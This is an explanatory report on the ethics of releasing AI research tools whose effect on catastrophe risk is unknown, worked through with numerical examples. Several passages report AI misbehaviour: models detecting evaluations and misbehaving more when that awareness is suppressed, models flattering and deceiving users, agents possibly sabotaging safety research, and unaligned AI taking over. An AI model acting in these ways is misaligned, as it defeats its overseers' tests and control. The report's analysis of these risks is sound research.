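# Is it permissible to build tools that could speed up either aligned or unaligned AI when their net effect is unknown?

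## What does it mean to build a tool that could help aligned or unaligned AI?

AI researchers share a lot of software, such as programs that run experiments, show what happens inside a neural network, or check mathematical proofs. These tools help people who are trying to make AI safer, but also people whose work makes it more dangerous. Often nobody can tell which effect is larger. Whether someone may build such a tool anyway is a question in the ethics of technology.

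In a hypothetical case, a few programmers can release software that automates machine-learning experiments. If they don't release it, the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, is 10%. If they do, the chance becomes either 8% or 12%, and nobody knows which. A tool's net effect is the change it makes to the chance of catastrophe, compared with not building it. Here the programmers know that the net effect is two percentage points, but not whether it is an increase or a decrease. These numbers are illustrative. A real tool from a small team would probably matter far less, and nobody could measure its effect this finely. This report will reuse the example because arguments that sound alike in words often lead to different answers when numbers are added.

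### A tool that runs experiments

Software much like the team's already exists. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former member of OpenAI who also led AI work at Tesla, published autoresearch, a 630-line script that anyone may reuse. According to VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI*, an AI agent receives a training script and a fixed time limit, typically five minutes on one graphics processor. The agent reads the script, makes a change that might improve it, such as a different learning rate or more layers, then trains the model and checks its score on text held back from training. It keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise undoes it and tries something else. Karpathy's agent ran 126 experiments in one night. Over two days it tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped. Together these cut the time needed to train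 a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

This loop does not depend on what the score measures. Within days, the founder of an advertising agency had adapted it to marketing by replacing the model's score with the rate of positive replies to an email. By August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had a loop of the same general form working on safety. Their agents, which run on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour and submit it for scoring on tests of a single fault, such as deception or a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The best methods reduced all ten faults in the study and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which experienced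 safety researchers had offered ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The humans had no chance to revise their ideas, however, and Chen and colleagues decline to call it a direct comparison. They have published their code.

*ReSI* (2026), a paper on automating safety work, groups these alignment agents with AIDE and AlphaEvolve, systems that search for better machine-learning code and better algorithms. This similarity creates the difficulty. Someone who runs such a system still has to choose the score and decide which lines of research to continue, and *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) points out that the score cannot supply that judgement. Whoever downloads the system therefore gets the labour it automates and chooses the direction of the research.

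*Infrastructure* means tools, software, data or hardware that many people use to do AI research, as opposed to a finished AI model. *Aligned* AI pursues what its developers and the people it affects would want on reflection, and *unaligned* AI does not. *Capabilities* are what AI systems can do, whatever their aims. When work meant to improve safety also makes AI systems more capable in general, the gain is a *capability externality*, a term borrowed from economics, where an externality is a side effect on other people. The 2026 forum post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* gives the usual example of training a model on human ratings of its answers. Researchers did this to make models do what people meant, and it also made the models more capable.

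### What "dual-use" means

In its oldest sense, "dual-use" describes technology with both civilian and military uses. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) describes a battlefield assistant from the defence contractor Palantir that runs on an adapted language model from EleutherAI, an open-source group. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that anyone had designed the model for war. They think AI has broader military uses than earlier technologies adopted from civilian life, such as lasers and combustion engines, because it can improve almost any other technology an army has.

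People who work on AI safety usually call a technology dual-use if it advances both alignment and capabilities. Charlie Steiner, who writes about alignment, applies the term to code assistants and clever literature search in *Take 2*. He thinks it is legitimate to build them for safety researchers, but adds that advancing them also gets them to everyone else sooner, even if the builder keeps the underlying model private. In the rest of this report, "dual-use" means able to advance both aligned and unaligned AI unless otherwise noted.

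Steiner has also proposed a more demanding sense of "dual-use", which he explains with the technology tree of a strategy game. Each discovery makes certain others reachable, and some branches eventually lead to superintelligent AI of several kinds, some good and some disastrous. A technology is dual-use in this sense if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. Whether it is good on balance depends on whether humanity's chances would improve if someone unlocked it today without spending resources on it, given what is already known and what the other players will do next. On this view, the same experiment runner could help in a year when safety researchers are short-staffed and do harm in a year when a careless laboratory is close to building a system it cannot control.

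This matters for the team because the 8% and 12% figures refer to outcomes at the end of the tree. Counting the safety and capabilities papers that used the tool would show that it is dual-use in the sense safety researchers usually mean. It would not establish the tool's net effect, because a hundred papers of either kind may not change how superintelligent AI turns out.

Another usage, easily confused with the others, concerns misuse. An alignment method makes an AI system do what somebody wants, and that person may be a criminal or a censor. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) therefore asks that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of dual-use risks, and *Position* (2026) warns that the alignment community is unintentionally building a toolkit for censorship. Both papers reject giving up on alignment. The risk they describe is an AI that obeys someone with bad aims, whereas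 the risk from unaligned AI is that nobody directs it. A tool can increase either risk while reducing the other.

### Ways of not knowing

"Nobody knows which" can describe several states of mind, and the ethics may differ between them.

Sometimes the odds are known. If a hundred earlier tools of the same kind had been released, and careful study had found that fifty lowered the chance of catastrophe and fifty raised it, the team could put the odds that its own tool will help at roughly even. More often the team has no such record but does have some evidence. For example, the programmers have talked to likely users, most of whom seemed to work on safety, so the team thinks it somewhat more likely than not that the tool will help. Philosophers call this kind of degree of belief, expressed as a probability, a *credence*. The number is rough, but the team can defend and revise it.

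*Cluelessness* is worse, because a person who is clueless about two acts has no adequate ground for saying which has the better overall consequences. The team can think of plausible ways its software could help a lot and plausible ways it could do a lot of harm, but it has no idea how to weigh them. Asked for its credence that the software will do more good than harm, the team might answer "fifty-fifty", but it wouldn't mean a probability of 50%. Someone who says a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads has grounds to object if a friend says 40%, whereas the team would have no grounds to object to 40% for its software.

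The distinction matters for calculating an act's *expected value*, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If every catastrophe is equally bad and nothing else is at stake, the act with the lower average chance of catastrophe has the higher expected value. With a credence of 50% in each effect, releasing the tool gives an average chance of 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 12% = 10%, the same as doing nothing. If the credence in the good effect is 60%, the average falls to 9.6%, and if it is 40%, the average rises to 10.4%. A clueless team cannot tell whether its credence should be 40% or 60%, so it cannot tell whether releasing the tool is better than doing nothing.

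An average doesn't show how far apart the possibilities are. *Variance* measures this spread by squaring each possibility's distance from the average, then averaging the squares using the same probabilities. In the even case, 8% and 12% are each two percentage points from 10%, so the variance is 4 and its square root, the standard deviation, is two points. Leaving the software unreleased gives 10% for certain, so the variance is zero. In the bare version of the case, the tool therefore makes the chance of catastrophe less predictable, which makes it harder to defend as a way of reducing uncertainty.

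### Permissible, and some neighbouring words

An act is *permissible* if doing it is not wrong. The team might be permitted to release its software even if another project would do more good, in which case releasing it is not *best*. It may also be permissible to keep the software private, in which case releasing it is not *required*.

*Blameless* is a judgment about a person. Suppose an adviser the team had every reason to trust gave it false figures, and the team released a tool it should have withheld. The release was wrong, but the programmers may deserve no blame. Conversely, a programmer may deserve criticism for never considering the risk, even if the release was permissible.

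Trusilo and Danks propose that people are responsible for the uses of their systems that they could reasonably have foreseen, not only the uses they intended. They imagine a villain's machine that kills a stranger whenever a certain person happens to take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. The person breathing causes a death but isn't guilty of it, because the death wasn't reasonably foreseeable. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head is still guilty if they refuse to think about where it will land. Trusilo and Danks add that developers may reduce or discharge their responsibility by taking steps to prevent harm, such as testing what a system can do and monitoring its use.

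Their subject is AI in war, but the standard applies here too. Our team can certainly foresee that laboratories will use an experiment runner to build more powerful systems, so "we made it for safety researchers" is a poor defence. The team cannot foresee whether the harm from those uses will exceed the good from the others. Under the foreseeability standard, the programmers are responsible for having considered that question, but the standard doesn't provide a way to answer it.

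All this concerns what one builder may do. Public regulation is a separate matter, because a law has to cover both careful and careless builders and somebody has to enforce it. A government could sensibly require a licence for tools that a conscientious team would have been right to release, and it could leave a wrongful release legal. For instance, the draft of the European Union's AI Act excluded systems meant exclusively for military purposes, but this did not settle what the developers of civilian AI owe to people in a war zone, which Trusilo and Danks go on to ask.

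### Proposals from 2026

Builders and funders are already making such decisions, with rougher numbers. In May 2026 Yudhister Kumar called for infrastructure that could turn more than $100 million of computing credits into mathematics useful for safety. He expects AI to be close to superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, and he thinks its mathematical ability is growing much faster than its ability to automate AI research. If he is right, there will be a period in which people can verify and understand AI systems faster than those systems improve. To use that period, they would need tools for stating safety problems precisely enough to prove things about them, tools for getting good proofs out of the models, and institutions able to spend money on the work at scale. Kumar also argues that proofs are most useful if alignment is hard, because ordinary trial-and-error methods may then fail.

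Commenters objected that theory helps capabilities as well. A full mathematical account of how neural networks learn could yield better ways of training them, and many theoretical results that have no such use yet could still turn out to have one. Some participants replied that capabilities advance by trial and error, while safety depends more on theory because it needs methods that work every time. Participants also noted that theory has contributed very little to deep learning in some twenty years. This supports the reply less than it seems to, because theory took a lot of time and effort in those years, and the proposal depends on its taking much less. Others doubted that proof was the obstacle, arguing that the harder step is turning a vague worry about AI into a mathematical problem.

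A second proposal is to improve the skills of the models themselves, which is a borderline case of infrastructure. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February by Greenblatt and Stastny, considers how people might hand over almost all safety work to AI systems. Such systems would need to be good at messy conceptual problems where nobody can easily check the answer. Greenblatt and Stastny want that ability to arrive early relative to more dangerous ones, and they concede that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. In reply, *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that the same weaknesses hold back AI research in general, so fixing them would speed up everything. It calls the plan a bad bet but admits uncertainty about whether its expected value is negative.

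Funding is available for tools very similar to the team's. *Request for Proposals*, from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that awards between $4.5 million and $5.5 million a year, invites open-source assistants that can design and run experiments and that users can adapt to many fields. Alignment research and interpretability are among the uses the institute particularly wants. An assistant that adapts easily to interpretability will also adapt easily to making models stronger, and the institute favours applicants who address dual-use risks and have a plan against misuse. Its current call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, still emphasises automation and aims for science and safety to accelerate "in tandem with AI".

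### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A defender of the team might say that building and releasing the tool is permissible because nobody can tell whether it will help or harm. This moral claim doesn't require evidence that the tool is beneficial, but it does require a principle about what people may do when they don't know the effects of their actions.

Or the defender might say that the tool narrows the spread of possible outcomes. This is an empirical claim, and the arithmetic above counts against it if the 10% is fixed. It could still be true if the 10% is uncertain and the tool does the most good where the danger is greatest. Even then, the defender would have to explain why a narrower spread is better when the average stays the same.

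The remaining defence is that no evidence yet shows net harm. How much this matters depends on how hard people have looked for harm. It would be reassuring after several years of serious study, but on the day of release it is true of almost any new tool, including one that will raise the chance of catastrophe to 12%.

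## How can one tool speed up both safety work and dangerous AI?

The team's experiment runner could lower or raise the chance of catastrophe with the same code, depending on the circumstances of its release, including who uses it, what was slowing them down, and how long remains before somebody builds an AI system that people cannot control. Writers on AI safety have described five ways that helping safety research can add to the danger. Several can operate at once, and under the right conditions most of them can also reduce the danger.

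### Shared bottlenecks

A tool speeds up research only if it eases whatever is holding the research back, and some obstacles hold back both safety and capabilities researchers. The weak conceptual reasoning of current AI systems may be one of them.

Greenblatt and Stastny, who are planning at Redwood Research for a handover of safety work to AI, favor working on that weakness anyway. They think it safest to hand the work to systems only slightly more capable than it requires, because people cannot control sufficiently capable systems. If AI stays bad at safety research for longer, the first system fit for the job will be more capable overall and therefore more dangerous.

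Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, makes a related case for improving AI systems' grasp of strategy. A system that understood its situation well might recognize that designing more powerful successors is too dangerous while nobody knows how to align them, and then help people arrange a pause. Dai adds that this could backfire, because a better grasp of strategy would also make an unaligned system better at taking over.

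The critic who called Redwood's plan a bad bet doubts that anyone can improve such an ability in isolation. For example, training models on logic problems has also improved their results on unrelated mathematics tests. The reasoning models that every large laboratory now builds grew out of telling models to think step by step, which had looked like a minor trick for getting better answers. The critic also thinks that trust in the AI is a greater obstacle to a handover than its competence, because today's models still flatter their users and sometimes deceive them.

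Defenders of such work often reply that a small group can add little to what the laboratories already spend. The critic answers that three claims are hard to believe together: the ability is easy to improve, it overlaps with capabilities, and the laboratories have already found every easy improvement. This is a good answer to someone who plans to train models to reason better, but it is weaker against the team, because a large laboratory probably already has a private experiment runner, and a public one would mostly help people who lack engineers.

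That suggests the net effect is more likely to be good if the tool supplies something that safety researchers lack but the laboratories have plenty of, such as engineering labour, while the laboratories are short of something else, such as chips. It is more likely to be bad if both groups lack what the tool supplies, because the laboratories have far more people and computers to make use of it.

### Serial time

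Even a tool that helps safety researchers more than anyone else could do harm by bringing powerful AI closer. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has used a deliberately simple model to argue this against researchers who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities.

Suppose that aligning a very powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel, so 180 competent people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four problems that take 25 years each. Different people or groups can work on the four problems at the same time, but adding people to any one problem doesn't speed it up, so the whole job takes at least 25 years.

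If powerful AI is 26 years away, the researchers can finish with a year to spare. Suppose a tool completes all 900 person-years of parallel work at once but brings powerful AI two years closer. The researchers then have 24 years for the remaining problems, which take 25 years however many people work on them, so they fail even though the tool did nine tenths of the work.

Soares thinks observing how current systems behave is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He points to Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of uninterrupted thought. He also thinks fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, so progress has to wait for a new generation. Near the end, more people will take the problem seriously and the number of researcher-years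 will rise quickly, but few calendar years will be left.

The model's result is so harsh partly because of the numbers chosen. Losing two years changes the outcome only if powerful AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If it is 40 years away, the researchers still have 38 years, which is more than the 25 they need. If it is 15 years away, they would have run out of time even without the loss.

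Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, so a fairer test uses a range of dates. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time from 10 to 40 years from now, which gives the serial work a 50% chance of finishing in time, and that the parallel work has an independent 70% chance. The chance that both succeed is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. A tool that brings every arrival date forward by two years lowers the serial work's chance to 13 in 30, or about 43%. If the tool also raises the parallel work's chance to 90%, the chance that both succeed rises to 39%, so the tool helps. If it raises the parallel work's chance only to 80%, the chance that both succeed falls slightly below 35%, so the tool does a little harm. These figures are invented, as Soares's are, but they show that his conclusion holds only if the deadline is known to be tight or the gain in parallel work is modest.

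The model also holds the 25 years fixed, but a research tool might shorten them. If automation cut each serial problem to 22 years, the 24 years left after losing two of the 26 would be enough. How much automation can shorten serial work is also an open question in economics. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why a million automated researchers would not work a million times as fast as one. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and can combine their results. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know, and each copy may become more intelligent over time. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, followed by a ceiling that rises only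 as methods for dividing and combining research improve.

This partly supports Soares, since extra researchers cannot remove every delay. But the ceiling applies to capabilities research too. If capabilities researchers are close to it, more automated labour will bring dangerous AI forward by less than the two years in the model. A tool that coordinates many agents raises the ceiling, so its net effect depends on which kind of research had more idle labour. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied these limits, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping.

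Soares makes an exception for some theoretical work that might advance capabilities, because it makes progress on the serial part and he expects the people doing it to be careful about what they publish. On this route, a tool for stating and checking new mathematical ideas is easier to justify than one that runs thousands of variations on current methods. Both are harder to justify if there is only just enough time left.

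### Unequal speed-up

The same software can save one group of researchers much more time than another. Suppose that running experiments takes up 60% of the time in capabilities research but only 30% in safety research, where people spend longer deciding what to measure. The team's tool makes running experiments ten times faster. A capabilities project that took 100 days now takes 46 (40 days of other work and 6 of experiments), so it is more than twice as fast. A safety project that took 100 days now takes 73, so it is only about a third faster.

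There is some reason to expect such a tool to speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that capabilities research has clear measures of success, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct, so an automated researcher gets useful feedback at every step. Researchers have no comparable score for whether a model is honest or would refuse an opportunity to seize power. They must also settle conceptual questions, such as what it means for an AI to accept correction, before they can design a test.

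Another weakness of alignment tests is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's study of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which mentioned that it might be under evaluation in about 1% of test transcripts. Its internal activity showed signs of this awareness in 29%. When the researchers suppressed that internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more. An automated researcher that keeps whatever improves a behavioural score could therefore keep changes that make a model better at recognising tests.

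The alignment agents that Chen and colleagues built improved scores on tests for ten faults, so the imbalance isn't complete. But people had already identified those faults and written the tests. Nobody has such a test for a fault that they haven't thought of or that the model hides.

The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, accepts much of this but still thinks people should try extremely hard to automate this research. He divides research by how people judge it. In some research, including much capabilities research, they only have to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment is sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, which is slower, but scientists have a good record of doing it. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and their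 record is much worse. Much of alignment research is normal science. Carlsmith proposes automating that part first and using the results to improve how people judge the rest, for instance by studying whether models that behave well on checkable tasks also behave well on tasks nobody can check.

His main reason is that if AI systems take over capabilities research while safety still depends on a small number of slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time. He doesn't think anyone should count on the problem being easy, on AI arriving late or on a long global pause. He also argues that building an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier, so it makes sense to aim for the AI researcher first.

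Lermen replies that people would need a trustworthy AI to supervise the automated researchers, which alignment research has yet to produce. The amount of work makes this problem more serious. He estimates that each day 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while 1,000 people reading full-time could read about 100 million words, or roughly one part in ten thousand. Carlsmith agrees that the plan could fail if people can't judge the work or stop AI systems from deliberately sabotaging it, and he still wants developers to hold capabilities back while the work goes on.

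On balance, Carlsmith's argument supports using automated labour on safety once it exists more strongly than it supports giving everybody more of it. His first answer to the worry about capability externalities is that safety projects can concentrate on using AI labour rather than on making it available sooner. He also thinks that safety-minded groups add little to the enormous sums already going into capabilities, and he favours speeding up some applications, especially those that overlap little with general capabilities. But a general experiment runner overlaps almost completely with general capabilities. The team could improve its position by building the parts that safety research is missing, such as better tests for deception, which would also shorten the 70 days of other work.

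### Uneven adoption

So far the danger has come from people using a tool to make AI more capable. A tool that only makes AI safer could also raise the risk if the wrong developers ignore it.

Some people who want more money to go to policy than to technical research argue that each new safety measure helps reckless laboratories get ahead if the law doesn't require it. They reason that careful laboratories adopt the measure anyway and lose time to testing and fixing what the tests reveal, while reckless ones mostly don't adopt it. They add that a laboratory with better AI improves its AI faster, and that the laboratory in front is the most likely to build the first system that could cause a catastrophe.

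Suppose a careful laboratory has a 60% chance of reaching powerful AI first, with a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. Its reckless rival has a 40% chance of being first, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%. A new testing tool then cuts the careful laboratory's risk to 3% but slows it down, so its chance of being first drops to 45%. The overall risk rises to about 12.4%, even though the careful laboratory's AI is now safer. If the laboratory's chance of being first had dropped only to 55%, the overall risk would have fallen slightly, to about 10.7%.

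So the argument holds only if testing takes a lot of time relative to the safety it adds. Its proponents offer no measurements of this, and they say the claim that caution slows a laboratory down may be their weakest premise. Careful testing may also help a laboratory avoid expensive failures and win customers who want reliable systems.

The money, time or performance that developers give up to make a system safe is often called a *safety tax*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the extreme example of a proposal to build no AI more powerful than that of 2010. Such AI couldn't cause a catastrophe, but the proposal would fail because many developers would give up too much by accepting it. If a tool lowers the tax, reckless developers have less reason to refuse it and careful ones lose less ground by using it. In the example of the two laboratories, suppose a tool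 with a low safety tax left the careful laboratory's chance of being first at 60%, and cut the risk to 3% if that laboratory came first and 12% if the reckless one did. The overall risk would fall to 6.6%. A law that made both laboratories use the tool could have a similar effect.

The tools that developers adopt most willingly tend to be those that make AI more useful. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that a system that does what its developer intends is both safer and a better product. Reckless developers would gladly adopt a tool that helped them build such systems, but it would also help them sell more and grow faster. An experiment runner is an extreme case, since a developer can use it entirely for speed, without doing any safety work with it.

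### Safer systems go further

People who feel protected sometimes take more risk, and AI developers may do the same. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but too dangerous for everybody else. Suppose a company will release a system only if it estimates the chance of disaster at below 1%. At 3%, the system stays in the laboratory and harms nobody. If safety work lowers the chance to 0.5%, the company releases the system, and the public's risk rises from zero to 0.5%. More safety work would then reduce that risk. Whether a tool helps therefore depends on how safe the system already was and on who decides about release.

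Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, take this idea much further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent her fall, but it will let her climb higher first. Anyone who cares about her should refuse, because a fall from a hundred feet would kill her, while a fall from four feet would break a few bones.

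Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI safety will fail at some point. Failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they postpone the failure while AI keeps improving.
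4. If someone expects an act to make things worse, they shouldn't do it.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle whose conclusion is hard to believe, and challenge readers to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising a scalpel, because that doesn't lead to more powerful scalpels.

Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to improve fast enough to keep preventing failure over a long period as the danger grows. Every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people and machines, and preventing all disasters takes much finer control than causing one. Even if safety usually stayed ahead, a brief lapse would be enough for failure. But their argument requires failure to be nearly certain, and in the team's example catastrophe has only a 10% chance of happening. Cappelen and colleagues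 also count smaller disasters as failure, but someone who expects no disaster of either size has no reason to accept the first premise.

Another reply is that we shouldn't aim to minimise the size of the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who will blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should save it, even though the first attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. They answer that AI is less predictable. A small early disaster might frighten people into preventing larger ones, and a record of safety might attract money that brings the worst disaster sooner. Both are possible, but they are reasons to estimate the total harm in each case, which the original argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

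The best reply, at least for research tools, relies on a point the three philosophers concede. Suppose the climber gets handles fixed to the rock instead of chalk. They help her climb higher, but she can also grab them as she falls. We can no longer judge how badly she will be hurt from the height of the fall, so the second premise may be false. Software that shows what is happening inside a model could work like the handles if it also lets people notice a failure early and shut the system down.

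A tool that limits the damage from AI failures can still make things worse if it doesn't limit the damage enough. Suppose the damage from a failure is the square of the AI's power. Without the tool, AI fails at a power of 4 and does 16 units of damage. With it, AI fails at a power of 6, which would do 36. If the tool also halves the damage from any failure, the total is 18, which is worse than having no tool. If it cuts the damage by two thirds, the total is 12, which is better. A bare experiment runner has no part that limits damage, so it can't help in this way. The argument also doesn't count against stopping the development of more powerful systems, which is the measure many people worried about AI most want.

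### Differential technological development

When dangerous and protective technologies advance together, a natural remedy is to change the order in which they arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines should come before engineered pathogens. Bostrom thought that outright bans on commercially valuable technologies would usually fail, so influencing the order was often the most anyone could do.

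People still use the idea to decide what to fund. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies it to the abilities of AI systems, and recommends that an international project especially speed up the helpful ones. Guest and colleagues want public institutions to aim for a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities. They suggest asking outside experts to look for ways a project could backfire, and sharing some findings only with groups working to reduce risk.

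Technologies are often hard to classify as protective or dangerous. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which looks purely defensive but may make a country readier to strike first by removing its fear of retaliation. Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology, and Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today. People who want to build a technology also have a motive to classify it as protective. Nielsen recommends that several independent groups judge each case and keep revising their judgements.

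Even if the team could measure the ratio exactly, a favourable ratio would not show that its tool lowers the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that protective work of all kinds advances by 10 units a year and dangerous AI is eight years away, so the world will have 80 units of protection when it arrives. The team's tool speeds up technical safety research by 20% and capabilities research by 10%, a ratio of two to one, so dangerous AI arrives in about 7.3 years. If all the protective work is technical research, it now advances by 12 units a year and reaches about 87 units by then, so the tool has helped.

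But some protective work takes time that a tool can't shorten. Legislatures need time to pass laws, governments need time to negotiate treaties, and on Soares's view some theory takes time however many people work on it. If only 3 of the 10 units a year come from research the tool can speed up, a 20% improvement raises those 3 to 3.6, and the total to 10.6 a year. Over 7.3 years this gives about 77 units, fewer than the 80 the world would have had without the tool, so the tool has done harm even though the ratio is still two to one in favour of safety.

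## What have earlier tools done, and can their net effect be measured?

The figures in these calculations are invented, so it would help to know what real tools have done. People have argued longest about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on human ratings mentioned earlier.

### Human feedback

In the usual version of the method, people pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second one scores highly.

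Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 in order to make AI safer. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge its actions and then train it towards the ones they judged best. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they had little interest in deeper difficulties, such as what to do when people can't tell whether an action is good. Christiano wanted to get the basic version working so that people would move on to those difficulties.

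The first project succeeded in 2017. A team at OpenAI then applied the method to language models, and others there turned it into a product. When ChatGPT became a worldwide success at the end of 2022, safety researchers began to argue about how much of that success their work had caused.

One critic thought that training with human feedback was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released much earlier to far less public excitement. The critic guessed that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and that most of this effect was due to human feedback. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a chat assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public had no idea how good language models already were. He thought that training it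 to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well. He also argued that if ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion, so should many other events, such as Microsoft's decision to invest in OpenAI, and the total would soon far exceed the investment there was to explain.

In 2023 Christiano offered what he called a wild guess that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He was assessing his own record, and the guess covers only his share of the work, not the whole method.

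Even a correct figure for how much human feedback sped up AI wouldn't give its net effect, because we would also need to know how much it helped safety research. In the earlier example with arrival dates spread over 10 to 40 years, bringing every date forward by four days lowers the chance that both the serial and the parallel part of safety research succeed from 35% to about 34.97%. Human feedback would make up for that if it raised the parallel part's chance from 70% to 70.05%. If it brought the dates forward by six months, it would have to raise that chance to about 72.4%. Christiano thinks there were real benefits, because more ambitious safety proposals use the same ingredients and researchers learned how to put theory into practice. But neither he nor the critic quantified them, so they could have agreed about the speedup and still disagreed about whether the work was worth doing.

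### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing, and the effects of their work on capabilities have been much harder to find. Researchers at Anthropic identified components called induction heads, which help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. The designers of Hyena, a 2023 network architecture meant to handle much longer texts, cited this work along with other interpretability research. Hyena became the standard example of a capability externality from interpretability.

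Some safety researchers thought interpretability research had almost no effect on AI capabilities. One asked for a single major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced, and someone offered the Hyena architecture. This is a weak example. Hyena's designers cited interpretability work, but that doesn't show they would have failed without it. The person who offered the example was also unsure whether Hyena would deliver what its designers promised.

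In 2023, researchers considered whether people should publish interpretability research at all. They knew of two cases in which interpreting particular networks had contributed to a capability gain. Most advances had come from broad insights and trial and error, without detailed understanding of what the networks were doing. Some interpretability methods make a model worse at its task, which gives capabilities researchers little reason to use them.

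The lack of harm so far might only mean that the tools were still poor, since the same group thought that better interpretability tools would probably help safety and capabilities together. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought its benefits had also been small so far. Another contributor suspected that alignment would require enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and expected anyone who understood networks that well to be able to make them far more capable. The group also warned that a few publications would probably have most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without doing harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

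### Automated research with a score

Tools that automate research have a shorter history, but people have measured them more carefully. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner explain how they scored the alignment agents described earlier, which worked on ten faults. For each fault, the agents tried to improve results on three to five tests at once. The score on each test is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new training closes, so a model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. This prevents an agent from scoring well overall by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on the third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give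 it 53%.

The 30 human ideas in the comparison came from 28 safety researchers, who spent up to eight hours each. On deception, the winning methods from several long agent searches closed 85% of the gap, while six people's proposals closed 20% on average. In its summary of the study, Anthropic compares the best method from each side and reports that the agents' was 20% better, a much smaller lead. Chen and colleagues add that picking the best of roughly 150 noisy results makes the winner look better than it is. The difference in cost is less open to doubt, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the human researchers received $150.

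The study contains less evidence about capability externalities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, so they were checking for losses. The check was coarse and let through drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten of the main results, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study did not set out to determine whether the same software could find ways to make models more capable.

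There is some reason to think Anthropic's system could also speed up capabilities research. Chen and colleagues found that its agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23% without a shared forum for their results, and 21% instead of 29% without a survey of earlier research. Each comparison rests on single runs, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But a forum and a literature survey would be just as useful to agents working on capabilities, and Anthropic has released the system for anyone to adapt.

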